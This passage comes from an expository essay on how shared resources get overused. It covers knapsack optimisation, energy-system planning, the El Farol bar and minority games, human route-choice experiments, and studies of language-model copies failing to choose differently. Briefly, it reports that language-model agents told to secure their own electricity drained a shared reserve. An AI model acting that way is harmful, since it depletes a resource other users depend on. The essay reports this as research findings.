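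The result also depends on the depletion threshold. Neither paper gives its value, but 25 agents can use at most 24,900 units of resource 1 per generation, so a threshold they pass near generation 1,200 can't be much above 30 million. The settling agents use about 6,000 units per generation and would pass the same threshold by about generation 5,000, so they avoid depletion only because the simulation stops at 2,000. When a stock doesn't regrow, slower use delays depletion. Das hopes the delay will give new technology or regulation time to help, which is plausible, but the model includes neither.

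### What if the agents can switch?

The model has no price that rises as a resource becomes scarce, and its agents don't change their packings in response to a shortage. This makes depletion look worse than it would be for anyone with a tolerable alternative.

Suppose 100 cooks each bake one pizza a day from five of 26 ingredients, labelled A to Z, and there are 10,000 portions of each ingredient. The vowels make the best pizza. If all the cooks use only the vowels, the vowels run out after 100 days. If the cooks spread their demand evenly over all 26 ingredients, everything lasts 520 days. But if any five ingredients make an acceptable pizza, the cooks can use the vowels first, move on to another five, and continue in this way for 500 days. They would have the best pizza for the first 100 days, and spreading demand evenly would have let them bake for only 20 more days.

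Diversity needs alternatives, and users could usually switch to those same alternatives after the best resource ran out, which is a problem for the argument that diversity helps. Diversity is more useful if switching is slow, for instance because a factory needs years to retool, or if some users can't switch at all. A hospital that depends on one metal benefits if everyone else starts using substitutes early.

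Das is right that actors that find the same best option concentrate their demand on whatever it requires, and that they can sometimes use less of a scarce input by giving up very little. But the example doesn't support the broader claim that variety itself makes solutions sustainable. It also doesn't support the claim that better reasoning generally depletes resources faster, since that depends on what the best option consumes.

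### Are there enough good alternatives?

One set of ten items can't show how much value actors usually lose by choosing different options. Bossek, Neumann and Neumann (2021), in *Exact Counting and Sampling of Optima for the Knapsack Problem*, found that in some kinds of knapsack problem the number of equally good best packings grows exponentially with the number of items. This happened where value and weight were closely related, as they may be when the profit on an investment is proportional to its size plus a fixed amount. A slight change in the sack's capacity could reduce the number of best packings from exponentially many to one.

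Their small example has five items and a capacity of 8. Item 2 alone weighs 8 and is worth 10. Items 3, 4 and 5 together weigh 6 and are also worth 10. If half the agents choose each packing, every agent still gets a value of 10, no item is used by more than half of them, and no item is indispensable. But agents that want to use as little weight as possible should all choose items 3, 4 and 5, because splitting raises the average weight from 6 to 7.

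Bossek and colleagues also show that a system can vary its answers without making them worse. Their method is a form of dynamic programming, which considers the items one at a time. For every possible capacity, it records in a table the highest value so far and the number of packings that achieve it. If including an item and leaving it out give the same value, it adds the two counts together. It then works backwards through the table, including each item with a probability that matches its share of the best packings, so that every best packing is equally likely to be drawn. If a thousand users made independent draws, each could receive a best packing and their choices could still differ.

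If there are few exact ties, an optimiser can look for near-optimal alternatives. The software finds the best score, sets a limit on how far an answer may fall short of it, and searches within that limit for an answer that does better on something else its users care about. Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, illustrate the possible gain with a problem whose only best answer scores 100 on the main goal and 1 on a secondary one. Accepting 99 on the main goal raises the secondary score to 100. They constructed this example, so it shows that such a gain is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

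In *Breeding Diverse Packings for the Knapsack Problem*, Bossek, Neumann and Neumann (2021) used a genetic algorithm for the opposite purpose from Das's simulation. They set a minimum value and rewarded a population of packings for using different items. When the algorithm combines two packings, it keeps every item they share, since an item with high value and low weight may be necessary in every good packing. Items 5 and 8 are such items in the ten-item example.

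Energy planners have found similar limits. In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Neumann and Brown (2019) looked for alternatives to the cheapest fully renewable electricity system for Europe. Spending 0.5% more let them vary onshore wind capacity by about 200 gigawatts in either direction. For 4% more, Europe could do without onshore wind, and for 7.5% more it could do without offshore wind. But every design within 10% of the lowest cost needed onshore or offshore wind, some hydrogen storage and a stronger grid. Neumann and Brown call such features must-haves. Planners can therefore reduce the demand for land by building turbines at sea, but this doesn't reduce the demand for resources that every turbine requires.

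Other designs can also use more of a resource than the cheapest one. *The optimal is not always the best* (de Tomás-Pascual, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 energy systems for Portugal in 2050, all within 10% of the lowest cost. Their environmental impacts ranged from 50% below those of the cheapest system to 350% above. The cheapest system used more land than at least three quarters of the alternatives, but less material than at least three quarters of them. Choosing an alternative at random would therefore probably save land but use more material.

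Systems with a more diverse mix of electricity sources also tended to have greater impacts, with rank correlations ranging from 0.39 for materials to 0.67 for ecotoxicity. This was probably due to the sources used rather than variety itself. The least diverse systems relied heavily on wind, which had low impacts in this model, while the most diverse ones used more solar power and batteries. Still, a policy of encouraging variety would have steered Portugal towards systems with greater impacts.

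An optimiser may also exhaust a resource because nobody included the remaining stock in the problem. *Materealistic?* (Mutke, Finke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of low-carbon energy systems for Europe. Such models typically minimise cost, and most ignore raw materials. The studies' plans included between 0.12 and 5.1 terawatts of new solar capacity, yet most plans would need around ten times Europe's population-based share of current reserves of gallium, indium, iridium and tellurium.

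That agreement is partly due to the review assuming the same mix of solar-panel and electrolyser types for every plan. Reserves can also grow as prices rise or mining improves, but Mutke and colleagues expect little growth for these four metals because they are mainly by-products of other mining. Even so, variety among the plans gave little protection when the planners had left the scarce materials out of their calculations.

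Optimisation that accounts for future shortages can protect a shared resource, at least one that regrows. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents told to maintain their own electricity supply drained a shared reserve when it regrew too slowly to keep up with their demand. Computed optimisers preserved the same reserve, even when each optimised only for its own supply, as long as they gave enough weight to later rounds.

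## How far can diverse rules of thumb keep demand within capacity?

The agents in Das's simulation ignore how crowded an option is, but people usually try to avoid a crowd. A commuter who expects a packed train may leave later, and a firm that expects its haulier to be busy may call another. But everyone else is making the same kind of guess, and if they all expect the same option to be crowded and avoid it, it tends to be less crowded than they expected.

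The economist Brian Arthur built a small model of this difficulty, which researchers now also use to test language models. It is named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagines 100 people who decide each week, without consulting each other, whether to go to the bar, which has room for 60. They know only how many people came in past weeks, and they go if they expect fewer than 60 others to turn up. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because all 100 go if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd.

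### Forecasts at the El Farol bar

Arthur wrote several dozen forecasting rules and gave each simulated person a random selection of, for example, 6, 12 or 23. Each person tracks how accurate their rules have been and follows the best one. Suppose the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone whose best rule is "the same as last week" expects 35 people and goes, and so does someone who expects a repeat of the 22 from two weeks ago. But someone who looks for a five-week cycle expects 76, and someone who mirrors last week's figure around 50 expects 65, so both stay home.

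Average attendance settled at 60 in all the experiments. At any time, about 60% of the rules in use forecast fewer than 60 people and 40% forecast more, although the rules in each group kept changing. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people who expected a crowd every third week stayed at home in those weeks. Arthur explains the average in a similar way. If 70% of the rules in use kept forecasting a crowd, only about 30 people would come. Rules that forecast about 30 would then become the most accurate, so more people would go.

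Arthur concedes that this argument is hard to make exact, and leaves readers to work out what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. If they also had the same record of each rule's accuracy, they would all follow the same rule every week, apart from ties, and the bar would have either no visitors or all 100. Zambrano (2004) later showed analytically why attendance in Arthur's simulation looks much as it would if people were randomising. *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol* cites a proof that average attendance lies between half the population and the capacity, which here means between 50 and 60, so it need not be exactly 60.

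Challet, Marsili and Ottino argue in *Shedding light on El Farol* that it is trivial for attendance to match the bar's capacity on average. If a rule is equally likely to forecast any number from 0 to 100, about 60% of its forecasts will be below 60, so anyone who follows it will go about 60% of the time. A hundred such people will fill the bar on average without learning anything. Challet and colleagues are interested instead in how far attendance strays from the average.

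An average attendance of 60 doesn't keep demand within capacity either. If 100 people each go with probability 0.6, independently, more than 60 turn up in about 46% of weeks. Nobody in Arthur's model has a reason to leave a safety margin, because anyone who expects a free place takes it. Diverse forecasts can therefore make overloads smaller, but not rare. Arthur plots 100 weeks of attendance but doesn't measure the swings. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design (2026)* describes them as significant.

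### The minority game

In 1997 two physicists, Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, replaced the bar with a choice between two equal sides, which made the swings easier to study. The rules of their minority game are as follows:

- In every round, each of N players chooses side A or side B without communicating. N is odd, so one side always has fewer players.
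- Attendance is the number of players on side A. Everyone on the less crowded side wins a point and everyone else gets nothing, so at most (N − 1)/2 players can win.
- All players see which side won in each of the last M rounds, but not how many players chose it. There are 2^M possible histories of this length.
- A strategy is a table that lists one side for every history. At the start, each player draws S strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game.
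- After each round, every strategy that would have picked the winning side earns a virtual point, whether or not its owner used it. Players follow their highest-scoring strategy and toss a coin if there is a tie.

A game is easy to play by hand if it has five players, who each have two strategies and remember only the last round. Only four strategies are possible: always choose A, always choose B, "repeat" (choose the side that won last time) and "switch" (choose the side that lost). Suppose A won the round before the game began.

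| Player | Strategies | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repeat, switch | A | A | B |
| 2 | always A, always B | A | A | A |
| 3 | switch, repeat | B | A | A |
| 4 | always B, always A | B | A | B |
| 5 | always B, switch | B | B | A |
| Winning side | | A, with 2 players | B, with 1 player | B, with 2 players |

In round 1 all the strategies have the same score, so each player chooses between theirs by coin toss, though both of player 5's strategies lead to B. Side A wins, so "always A" and "repeat" each earn a virtual point. The four players who own one of these follow it in round 2, and all four choose A. B wins, so "always B" and "switch" catch up. Every strategy now has one point, and coin tosses decide again in round 3. If they turn out as in the table, "always B" and "repeat" take the lead. Every player owns one of these, so in round 4 all five choose B and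 nobody wins.

The group has won five of a possible eight points. Between them, the players hold every possible strategy with a one-round memory, yet they still crowd together every second round.

### Short and long memories

The usual measure of coordination is the variance of attendance divided by the number of players. Players who choose by tossing fair coins produce a variance of 1/4 per player. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated groups of 11 to 1,001 players with two strategies each, generally for 10,000 rounds. To a good approximation, the variance per player depended only on 2^M/N, the number of possible histories per player. It was far above 1/4 when this ratio was small, fell to a minimum well below 1/4 near 0.5, and slowly climbed back towards 1/4 as the ratio grew further.

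The table shows this for 101 players. The figures for memories of 2 and 10 rounds come from approximate formulas in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, by Hart, Jefferies and colleagues.

| Memory M | Histories per player | Standard deviation of attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | about 10 to 14 |
| 6 | 0.63 | well below 5 (the minimum) |
| 10 | 10.1 | about 4.8 |
| Coin tosses | | 5.0 |

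With a short memory, the players behave as they did in the hand-played game. Savit and colleagues follow a single history each time it comes up. The first time, the players split roughly at random and one side wins. Every strategy that lists this side for this history gains a point. The second time, about a quarter of the players choose the other side, because both of their strategies list it. The remaining three quarters choose the side that won before, so the other side wins. The scores are then level again, and the third split is roughly random.

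These swings grow in proportion to the number of players, as swings do when players' choices are correlated. For 101 players, a standard deviation of 10 to 14 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.03 to 0.07 between any two players' choices.

With a very long memory, there are so many possible strategies that the players' tables are nearly unrelated, and the group behaves almost as if everyone were tossing coins. The group does better than that at intermediate memory lengths, so the players' choices there must be negatively correlated on average. A tiny correlation is enough, since among 101 players a correlation of −0.01 between every pair would remove the swings altogether.

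The history need not contain useful information. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, by Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, cites simulations in which a random signal replaced the real record of winners and the group behaved in nearly the same way. A signal can thus make people crowd together just because they all see it and adjust to it.

### Why opposed crowds cancel out

Hart and colleagues explain the swings by pairing each strategy with its exact opposite, which lists the other side for every history. The people who follow a strategy form a crowd, and those who follow its opposite form an anticrowd. Whenever the crowd goes to A, the anticrowd goes to B, so only the difference between their sizes affects attendance. If n players follow a strategy and n′ follow its opposite, the formula is

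variance of attendance = sum over all pairs of ¼(n − n′)²

Each pair moves attendance up or down by half the difference between its two groups, and squaring that half gives the factor of ¼. Different pairs are unrelated, so their variances add.

Suppose 40 players follow one strategy and 38 follow its opposite. Together they contribute a variance of 1, whereas 78 people tossing coins would produce a variance of 19.5. If only two players follow the opposite strategy, the contribution rises to 361. Two large groups whose members all act alike can therefore be much steadier than the same number of independent individuals, if the groups are opposed and similar in size.

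When players have short memories, the groups following opposite strategies are unequal in size. For a memory of two rounds, Hart and colleagues reduce the possible strategies to eight representative ones, which hardly changes the size of the swings. Whenever a strategy earns a point, its opposite doesn't, so the opposite of the best strategy is the worst. A player who draws two strategies at random follows the best one if either draw produced it (probability 15/64), but follows the worst only if both draws produced it (probability 1/64). Among 101 players, about 24 follow the best strategy and only one or two follow its opposite.

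When players remember five rounds, the most popular strategy and its opposite both tend to have many followers, so their choices largely cancel out. When they remember ten, there are 2,048 representative strategies for 101 players. Most strategies in use then have a single follower and nobody using the opposite strategy, so the swings are close to those of coin tosses.

Hart and colleagues counted the followers of each strategy in their simulations, put the counts into the formula and got almost the same swings as the simulations produced. This is good evidence that unequal crowds account for the swings, but it doesn't by itself explain why the crowds become so well matched at intermediate memories.

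Copying the most successful player can destroy this balance. Challet and Zhang ran a version in which a copy of the best player regularly replaced the worst. When the copies were perfect, the whole population eventually had the same strategies, and they report "tremendous waste", even though each copy started with its scores at zero and could therefore choose differently from the original. When they gave some of the copies one new strategy, the swings shrank and players won more on average.

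### When more strategies make things worse

Challet and Zhang found that giving players more strategies tended to lower their average success, even though it gave the group as a whole more variety to draw on. Their 1,001 players had a memory of five rounds and between two and nine strategies each. Players with more strategies switched more often, frequently to one that had looked good while they weren't using it.

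Marsili and colleagues calculated that, in a very large population, players crowd together once the number of histories per player falls below about S/2 − 0.66, where S is the number of strategies each player has. This threshold is 0.34 for two strategies, 0.84 for three and 1.34 for four. A group of 101 players with a memory of seven rounds has 1.27 histories per player. That is well above the threshold for two or three strategies but just below the threshold for four, where coordination starts to deteriorate.

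The three-quarters argument suggests why. A player with two strategies has a one in four chance that neither lists the side that won last time. With four strategies, the chance is one in sixteen, so as many as 94% of players could crowd onto the same side. Extra strategies increase variety, but they also make each player more likely to have one close to the current favourite.

Marsili and colleagues compare this with the tragedy of the commons. As long as the record of winners contains patterns, each player has an incentive to consider more strategies to exploit them. When everyone does so, the patterns vanish and the group coordinates less well. The incentives resemble those of Hardin's herdsmen, although no resource runs out in the minority game.

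Correcting how players score their strategies can also reduce the swings, with no downside for the players. Suppose 51 players choose A and 50 choose B, so B wins. A player on A gives a virtual point to any unused strategy that would have picked B. But if that player had moved, B would have had 51 players and lost. Unused strategies therefore look better than they are, which keeps players switching. Marsili and colleagues corrected for this by adding a bonus to the score of whichever strategy a player was using. In a crowded game, even a tiny bonus reduced the swings substantially. With a bonus large enough to offset the error fully, the group came close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. At such an equilibrium, having more strategies improves coordination.

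The bonus also raises a player's own winnings, so players gain by switching less often, unlike a herdsman, who loses money by holding back an animal. Individual incentives can also favour longer memories. When Challet and Zhang let memory evolve from two rounds, its average length increased and then levelled off, and Savit and colleagues expect that some kinds of evolution would lead a group out of the crowded range. The tragedy therefore results from fixed memories and a particular scoring error, and would probably not persist in a group that could change both.

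### What people do

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, tested how well people spread themselves over two roads. In each of 12 sessions, 18 participants, mostly law and economics students, each chose 200 times between a main road and a side road. The main road took 6 units of time plus 2 for every driver on it, and the side road took 12 plus 3 for every driver. Both took 30 units when 12 people used the main road and 6 used the side road, and then nobody could save time by switching. Participants earned more money for shorter trips. In half the sessions they learned only their own travel time, and in the other half they also learned the time on the other road.

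The average number of drivers on the side road was close to 6, at 5.98 in the sessions with less information and 6.06 in those with more, but the number kept fluctuating until the end. The standard deviation was between 1.53 and 1.94 in every session, compared with 2.0 if each driver had independently taken the side road with probability one third. The variance was about 20% lower than for such random drivers when people knew only their own time, and about 30% lower when they knew both.

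The remaining swings added little travel time because one extra car causes only a short delay. Given the travel times in the experiment, each unit of variance adds 5 units to the group's total travel time, so the average trip took a little under 31 units instead of 30. Swings of the same size could do far more damage on a resource that fails outright above its limit.

Participants also responded to the same experience in opposite ways. Selten and colleagues classified 44% of them as direct responders, who tended to change roads after a slow trip, and 14% as contrary responders, who tended to change after a fast one, presumably because they expected others to flock to the fast road. The other 42% fitted neither description. Direct and contrary responders work a little like a crowd and an anticrowd, although there were about three times as many direct responders. In every session, people who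 changed roads more often tended to earn less, as frequent switchers do in the minority game.

These differences may have developed during the experiment. Selten and colleagues simulated 18 identical drivers who repeated whatever had worked well, and the drivers gradually developed different habits, much like the participants'. But only one of 12,100 combinations of starting values matched the experiment on all six measures, so the simulation is weak evidence that people learn this way.

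Other experiments use market-entry games, in which entering a market pays more than staying out only while the number of entrants is below some capacity. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* reports that total entry closely matched the theoretical prediction, while individuals still differed widely after practice. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, suspected that most experiments had been too short, or had changed the capacity too often, for people to settle down. Their theory predicts that players eventually split into those who always enter and those who never do, which would end the swings.

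Duffy and Hopkins therefore had people play an unchanging game for 100 rounds. Participants who learned only their own earnings began to sort themselves only near the end, and telling them the total number of entrants made little difference. Those who could see what each individual had done sorted themselves much sooner. The learning theories under test predicted no such benefit, but it makes intuitive sense that people would give up on a market more easily after seeing the same few others enter it every time.

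Knowing more about the other players doesn't always help. In *A Laboratory Experiment on the Minority Game* (Bottazzi, 2003), fixed groups of five played 100 rounds, and full information about others' choices didn't significantly improve their results. An earlier report, *Coordination and self-organization in minority games* (Bottazzi and Devetag, 2002), adds that the groups did better on average than random players whatever information they had, and that many participants showed inertia, which has much the same effect as the bonus for the strategy in use. *The Minority Game Unpacked* (Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner, 2014) reports that, in a version with teams of three, teams that thought more strategically led their rivals to become more self-centred, so here too people's rules adapted to each other.

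In all of these groups, the same people met 100 or 200 times under rules that didn't change, which gave them time to settle into different habits. Users of an app mostly lack this advantage. Regular commuters on one road may come close to having it, but drivers diverted around a crash don't.

### Different rules or different responses?

People can use many different rules and still all make the same choice. Suppose the 100 people at El Farol use ten different forecasts, with ten people relying on each. The first forecast is last week's attendance, the second is the average of the last two weeks, and so on up to ten weeks. After ten weeks with 30 visitors each, all ten forecasts are 30, so all 100 people go. The following week, only the one-week and two-week averages are above 60, so 80 people go and the bar is overfull again.

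If all 100 people instead follow a single rule and each toss their own coin, about 50 come on an average night, and more than 60 come in fewer than 2% of weeks. But this leaves ten places empty on average, and someone has to persuade people to stay at home when there is probably room.

Fixed habits can do even better. If 60 people always go and 40 never do, the bar is exactly full every week, much as in the markets where Duffy and Hopkins's participants sorted themselves. But people with fixed habits don't respond to news. If the bar closes a room and has space for only 40, the same 60 will still turn up until some change their habits.

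## Can copies of one AI model stay out of each other's way?

The participants in the road and market experiments brought different habits or developed them over 100 or 200 rounds, but copies of one AI model start out identical. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, two copies with the same instructions will always choose the same option, which is the worst outcome in anti-coordination.

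Suppose two copies must each choose charging point A or B, and each gets a payoff of 1 only if they choose differently. Each cell of the table lists copy 1's payoff first.

| | Copy 2 chooses A | Copy 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 chooses A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Copy 1 chooses B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Either charging point would suit either copy equally well. But any reasoning that leads copy 1 to choose A will also lead copy 2 to choose A, and cleverer reasoning doesn't help, because both copies will arrive at it. To choose different points, they need something that tells them apart, such as a number, or they need to choose at random.

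Two players with many options can usually avoid making the same choice by picking at random. A player who picks uniformly from n options differs from the other player with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the other player does, because each option has a 1/n chance of being picked. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that no strategy guarantees more. If the other player also picks uniformly at random, every choice has the same 1/n chance of a collision. The guarantee is 50% with two options, 90% with ten and 96% with the 26 letters of the alphabet. Two players using this method would match only 1/n of the time, so players who can randomise should find it much easier to differ than to match.

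Larger groups can't rely on chance in this way. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show that if N copies draw independently from the same probabilities over K options, the chance that they all end up with different ones is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If ten copies each choose one of ten charging points independently and at random, the chance that they all choose different points is about 0.04%. If the copies were numbered from 1 to 10 and each knew to take the charging point with its own number, they could all choose different points every time.

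### Sixteen models and twelve questions

Ballestero and colleagues tested how well language models manage this in practice. They put 12 open questions to 16 models and 301 people in the United States, asking them to name, for example, a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. The experiment had three treatments. In the picking treatment, any valid answer would do. In the coordination treatment, an answer earned a reward only if it matched another randomly chosen player's, and in the divergence treatment only if it differed.

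People played against other people for a possible bonus of $1, while the models were only told that there was a reward. Each model answered every question 50 times under each treatment, with no memory of earlier answers. The table shows the agreement rates, averaged over the 12 questions.

| Treatment | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 37% |
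| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Divergence | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of the same model gave the same answer less than half as often when the instructions rewarded different answers as when any answer would do, so their similarity isn't fixed. But even when rewarded for differing, they gave the same answer almost eight times as often as people did. Identical reasoning helps when everyone needs to do the same thing, such as holding back from a shared stock, but hinders when they need to do different things.

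The models' written reasoning suggests that they usually understood the task. When Ballestero and colleagues had another model classify this reasoning, the most common strategy in the divergence treatment was to look for an obscure answer. But copies looking for an obscure answer tend to find the same one. When the models tried to name a letter that nobody else would name, they chose Q about 33% of the time. On the same task, people chose their most common letter only 7% of the time.

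Collision rates also varied widely between models. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 collided 11% of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, collided 93% of the time, about as often as when any answer was acceptable. Without that model, the average would be 23% instead of 27%. Models designed to reason in writing before answering were better at differing than the others.

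Comparing copies of one model with pairs of people is a little unfair, because two people are never copies of each other. Pairs of different models are a closer equivalent, and they still collided 9% of the time, more than twice the rate for people. Pairs of models that gave similar answers in the picking treatment also tended to collide more in the divergence treatment, so the similarity of two models' ordinary answers helps predict how often they will collide when they need to differ.

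### Can randomness separate the copies?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers with a single word, A or B, and gives A a probability of 90% at temperature 1.

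| Temperature | Chance of A | Chance of B | Two copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |

Raising the temperature can't push the agreement rate below 50%, the rate two coin tosses would give. A model that writes whole sentences may start producing nonsense long before the rate falls that far. Ballestero and colleagues had to leave out some models for this reason when they repeated the experiment at the highest and lowest temperatures each model allowed.

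For the ten remaining models, the lowest temperature clearly raised agreement in all three treatments. The highest temperature lowered it, but by too little to rule out chance, and people were still better than the models at differing. A higher temperature also makes copies less likely to match when they need to.

Temperature can't explain most of the differences between models. Gemma 3 27B and a small DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters both ran at a temperature of 0.5, yet Gemma's copies collided 93% of the time and DeepSeek's 12%. One possible reason is that the DeepSeek model wrote far more. Over about 600 answers in the divergence treatment, it produced about 32,000 sentences of reasoning, while the Gemma model produced 119. Text is generated through random draws, so two copies have many more chances to diverge when they write more.

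An experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows how quickly small risks of collision add up. Two copies of a model had to collect eight balls. At each step both chose a ball at the same time, and a copy got its ball only if the other had chosen a different one. At temperature 0 the copies never finished within the ten-step limit, because after every collision both changed their choice in the same way. At higher temperatures they sometimes chose different balls. But copies that choose with the same probabilities can avoid a collision at most 7/8 of the time with eight balls left, 5/6 with six, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two. They can therefore finish in the minimum four steps at most 27% of the time, whatever the temperature.

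Ballestero and colleagues also asked the models to list 100 valid answers, or all of them if there were fewer, and then choose one at random. Most models easily filled the list, so a shortage of ideas can't explain the collisions. Two copies that both used this method agreed 12% of the time, compared with 27% when they simply tried to differ. If they had drawn evenly from identical full lists, they would have agreed only about 2% of the time, so their choices were far from random.

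Oddly, the copies did best when one used a list and the other simply tried to differ. They then matched just 4% of the time, almost as rarely as two people did. Presumably the different procedures helped. Someone who owned both agents could easily arrange this, though somebody would still have to decide which agent gets which procedure.

Giving the copies different personas helped less. Ballestero and colleagues told them to answer on behalf of people with various ages, jobs and levels of education, taken from the human participants. The copies then behaved somewhat more like people, but they still collided significantly more often than people did. Across all pairs of models, the personas did not improve results in the divergence treatment.

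An operator that wants agents to spread out might do better to exploit a weakness of the models. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which players win by making the same choice. In these games, the model GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then took the first option on the list, although the order was random. This habit prevents matches when players see different orders, so the operator could shuffle the list separately for each agent.

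### Does it help to know that the other player is a copy?

In principle, an agent that knows it is facing a copy of itself should realise that the two will reason alike and that it should therefore randomise. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models they were facing copies, the models mentioned randomising more often in their reasoning. But collisions in the divergence treatment fell by only about two percentage points on average, which could be chance. Collisions fell more for the models that don't reason in writing before answering. Telling the models that the other player was a person had no clear effect either.

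The information can even do harm. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can signal by turning a light on or off, but the players have never agreed on what the light means. A correct guess then earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can instead reveal the animal, which lowers the pair's reward to a guaranteed 5 points.

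GPT-5.2 took the safe option about 75% of the time. After reading that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise, it turned on the light no matter which animal it had seen, apparently relying on a shared code that didn't exist, so the light gave its partner no information.

If two copies each expect the other to take A, both will move to B, so predicting the other player fails in the same way as a shared forecast at El Farol. Yuan and colleagues asked copies to predict each other's next choice in the ball game. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when both had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones.

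Some newer models do much better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single rounds of various games without communicating, after telling them that every other player was running the same model. Each copy stated how likely it was to choose each action. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, and 0 means that the players did as well as in a Nash equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. In the charging example, copies that choose by tossing coins would score 0, and copies that make different choices only a quarter of the time would score −0.5.

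Anti-coordination was the hardest game for the 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three of Google's Gemma models scored below −0.5, much worse than tossing coins. The other two models, which run only on their companies' servers, did far better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven types of game. Size didn't explain the results among the open-weight models, which were all fairly small (1 to 14 billion parameters).

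The high scores are surprising, because two copies with identical input shouldn't be able to beat coin tosses in a symmetric game with two actions. If each chooses A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half. Something must therefore have distinguished the copies of the stronger models from each other. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe a method in which the copies play as Player 1 and Player 2. Player 1 could naturally take the first option and Player 2 the second. Unequal payoffs might also have made one way of dividing the actions stand out. Removing the player numbers would show how much they mattered.

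Most shared resources have more than two users. Sinishaw and colleagues also tested congestion games with four to six players in two teams, where everyone earns less as the total load on a resource rises. With two actions to choose from, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51 and Gemma 4 e4B scored 0.49, but eight of the other nine open-weight models scored below 0. With three actions, even these two scored slightly below 0. Each team game ran only eight or nine times, so small differences mean little. More importantly, the two strongest models didn't play the team games because running them would have cost too much, so we don't know whether their success in pairs carries over to larger groups.

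### Choosing a road forty times

Copies that face the same choice repeatedly have a chance to settle into different habits, as people do. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two roads in each of 40 rounds. Travel on either road cost 210 points plus 10 for every agent on it. If nine agents took each road, each trip cost 300 points and no agent could gain by switching.

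One sample history in the paper shows 13 of the 18 agents on one road in the first round, 1 in the second and 14 in the third. The agents saw that the other road was nearly empty and moved there together. When 17 agents share a road, the average cost across all 18 is 371 points instead of 300.

Language models have no memory between calls, so each agent's only information about earlier rounds came from its prompt. Goodyear and colleagues varied the prompt in three ways. It contained either a full transcript, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, or a short summary of past results. It gave either the agent's payoffs or its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned with the best choice. It showed either everyone's choices or only the agent's own.

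Summaries made the biggest difference. In a typical round, the less popular road attracted only about 15% of the agents with full transcripts and about 40% with summaries. If all 18 agents had chosen by coin toss, it would have attracted 41% on average. The summaries therefore stopped the agents from crowding onto one road, but split them only about as evenly as chance would.

None of this would have shown up in long-run averages. When agents received full transcripts and payoffs, each road averaged within 0.03 drivers of nine. The same was true in the earlier experiment with people that Goodyear and colleagues copied. After informally reading the transcripts, Goodyear and colleagues suspect that these agents often considered only the previous round.

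Regret feedback had mixed effects in the game with two roads, and brought play clearly closer to equilibrium only when Goodyear and colleagues added a third route that used the busy part of both roads. In equilibrium, all 18 agents take that route and lose 360 points each, instead of the 300 they would lose without it. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road leaves every driver worse off. When agents received summaries and regret feedback, more than 17 took the new route on average, compared with fewer than 15 people in the original experiment. The feedback helped the agents converge on one route, which is different from helping them spread out, and their steadier play made them lose more points.

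Agents that saw only their own results switched roads less often in both games. Agents with more information sometimes predicted what the others would do and then followed the crowd anyway. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found a related effect in 13 models. When agents could see which choices were popular and the influence was strong, the first 30 agents' choices were a better predictor of later agents' choices than the options' own appeal. That study measured popularity rather than congestion, but agents that copy each other's product choices could presumably copy each other's road choices too.

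This doesn't mean that agents should always know less. Goodyear and colleagues showed the agents only how many drivers had taken each road. Such totals hardly helped Duffy and Hopkins's participants either, but records of individual choices did. It is also unclear how newer models would behave, since all 18 agents ran a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

### Telling real agents apart

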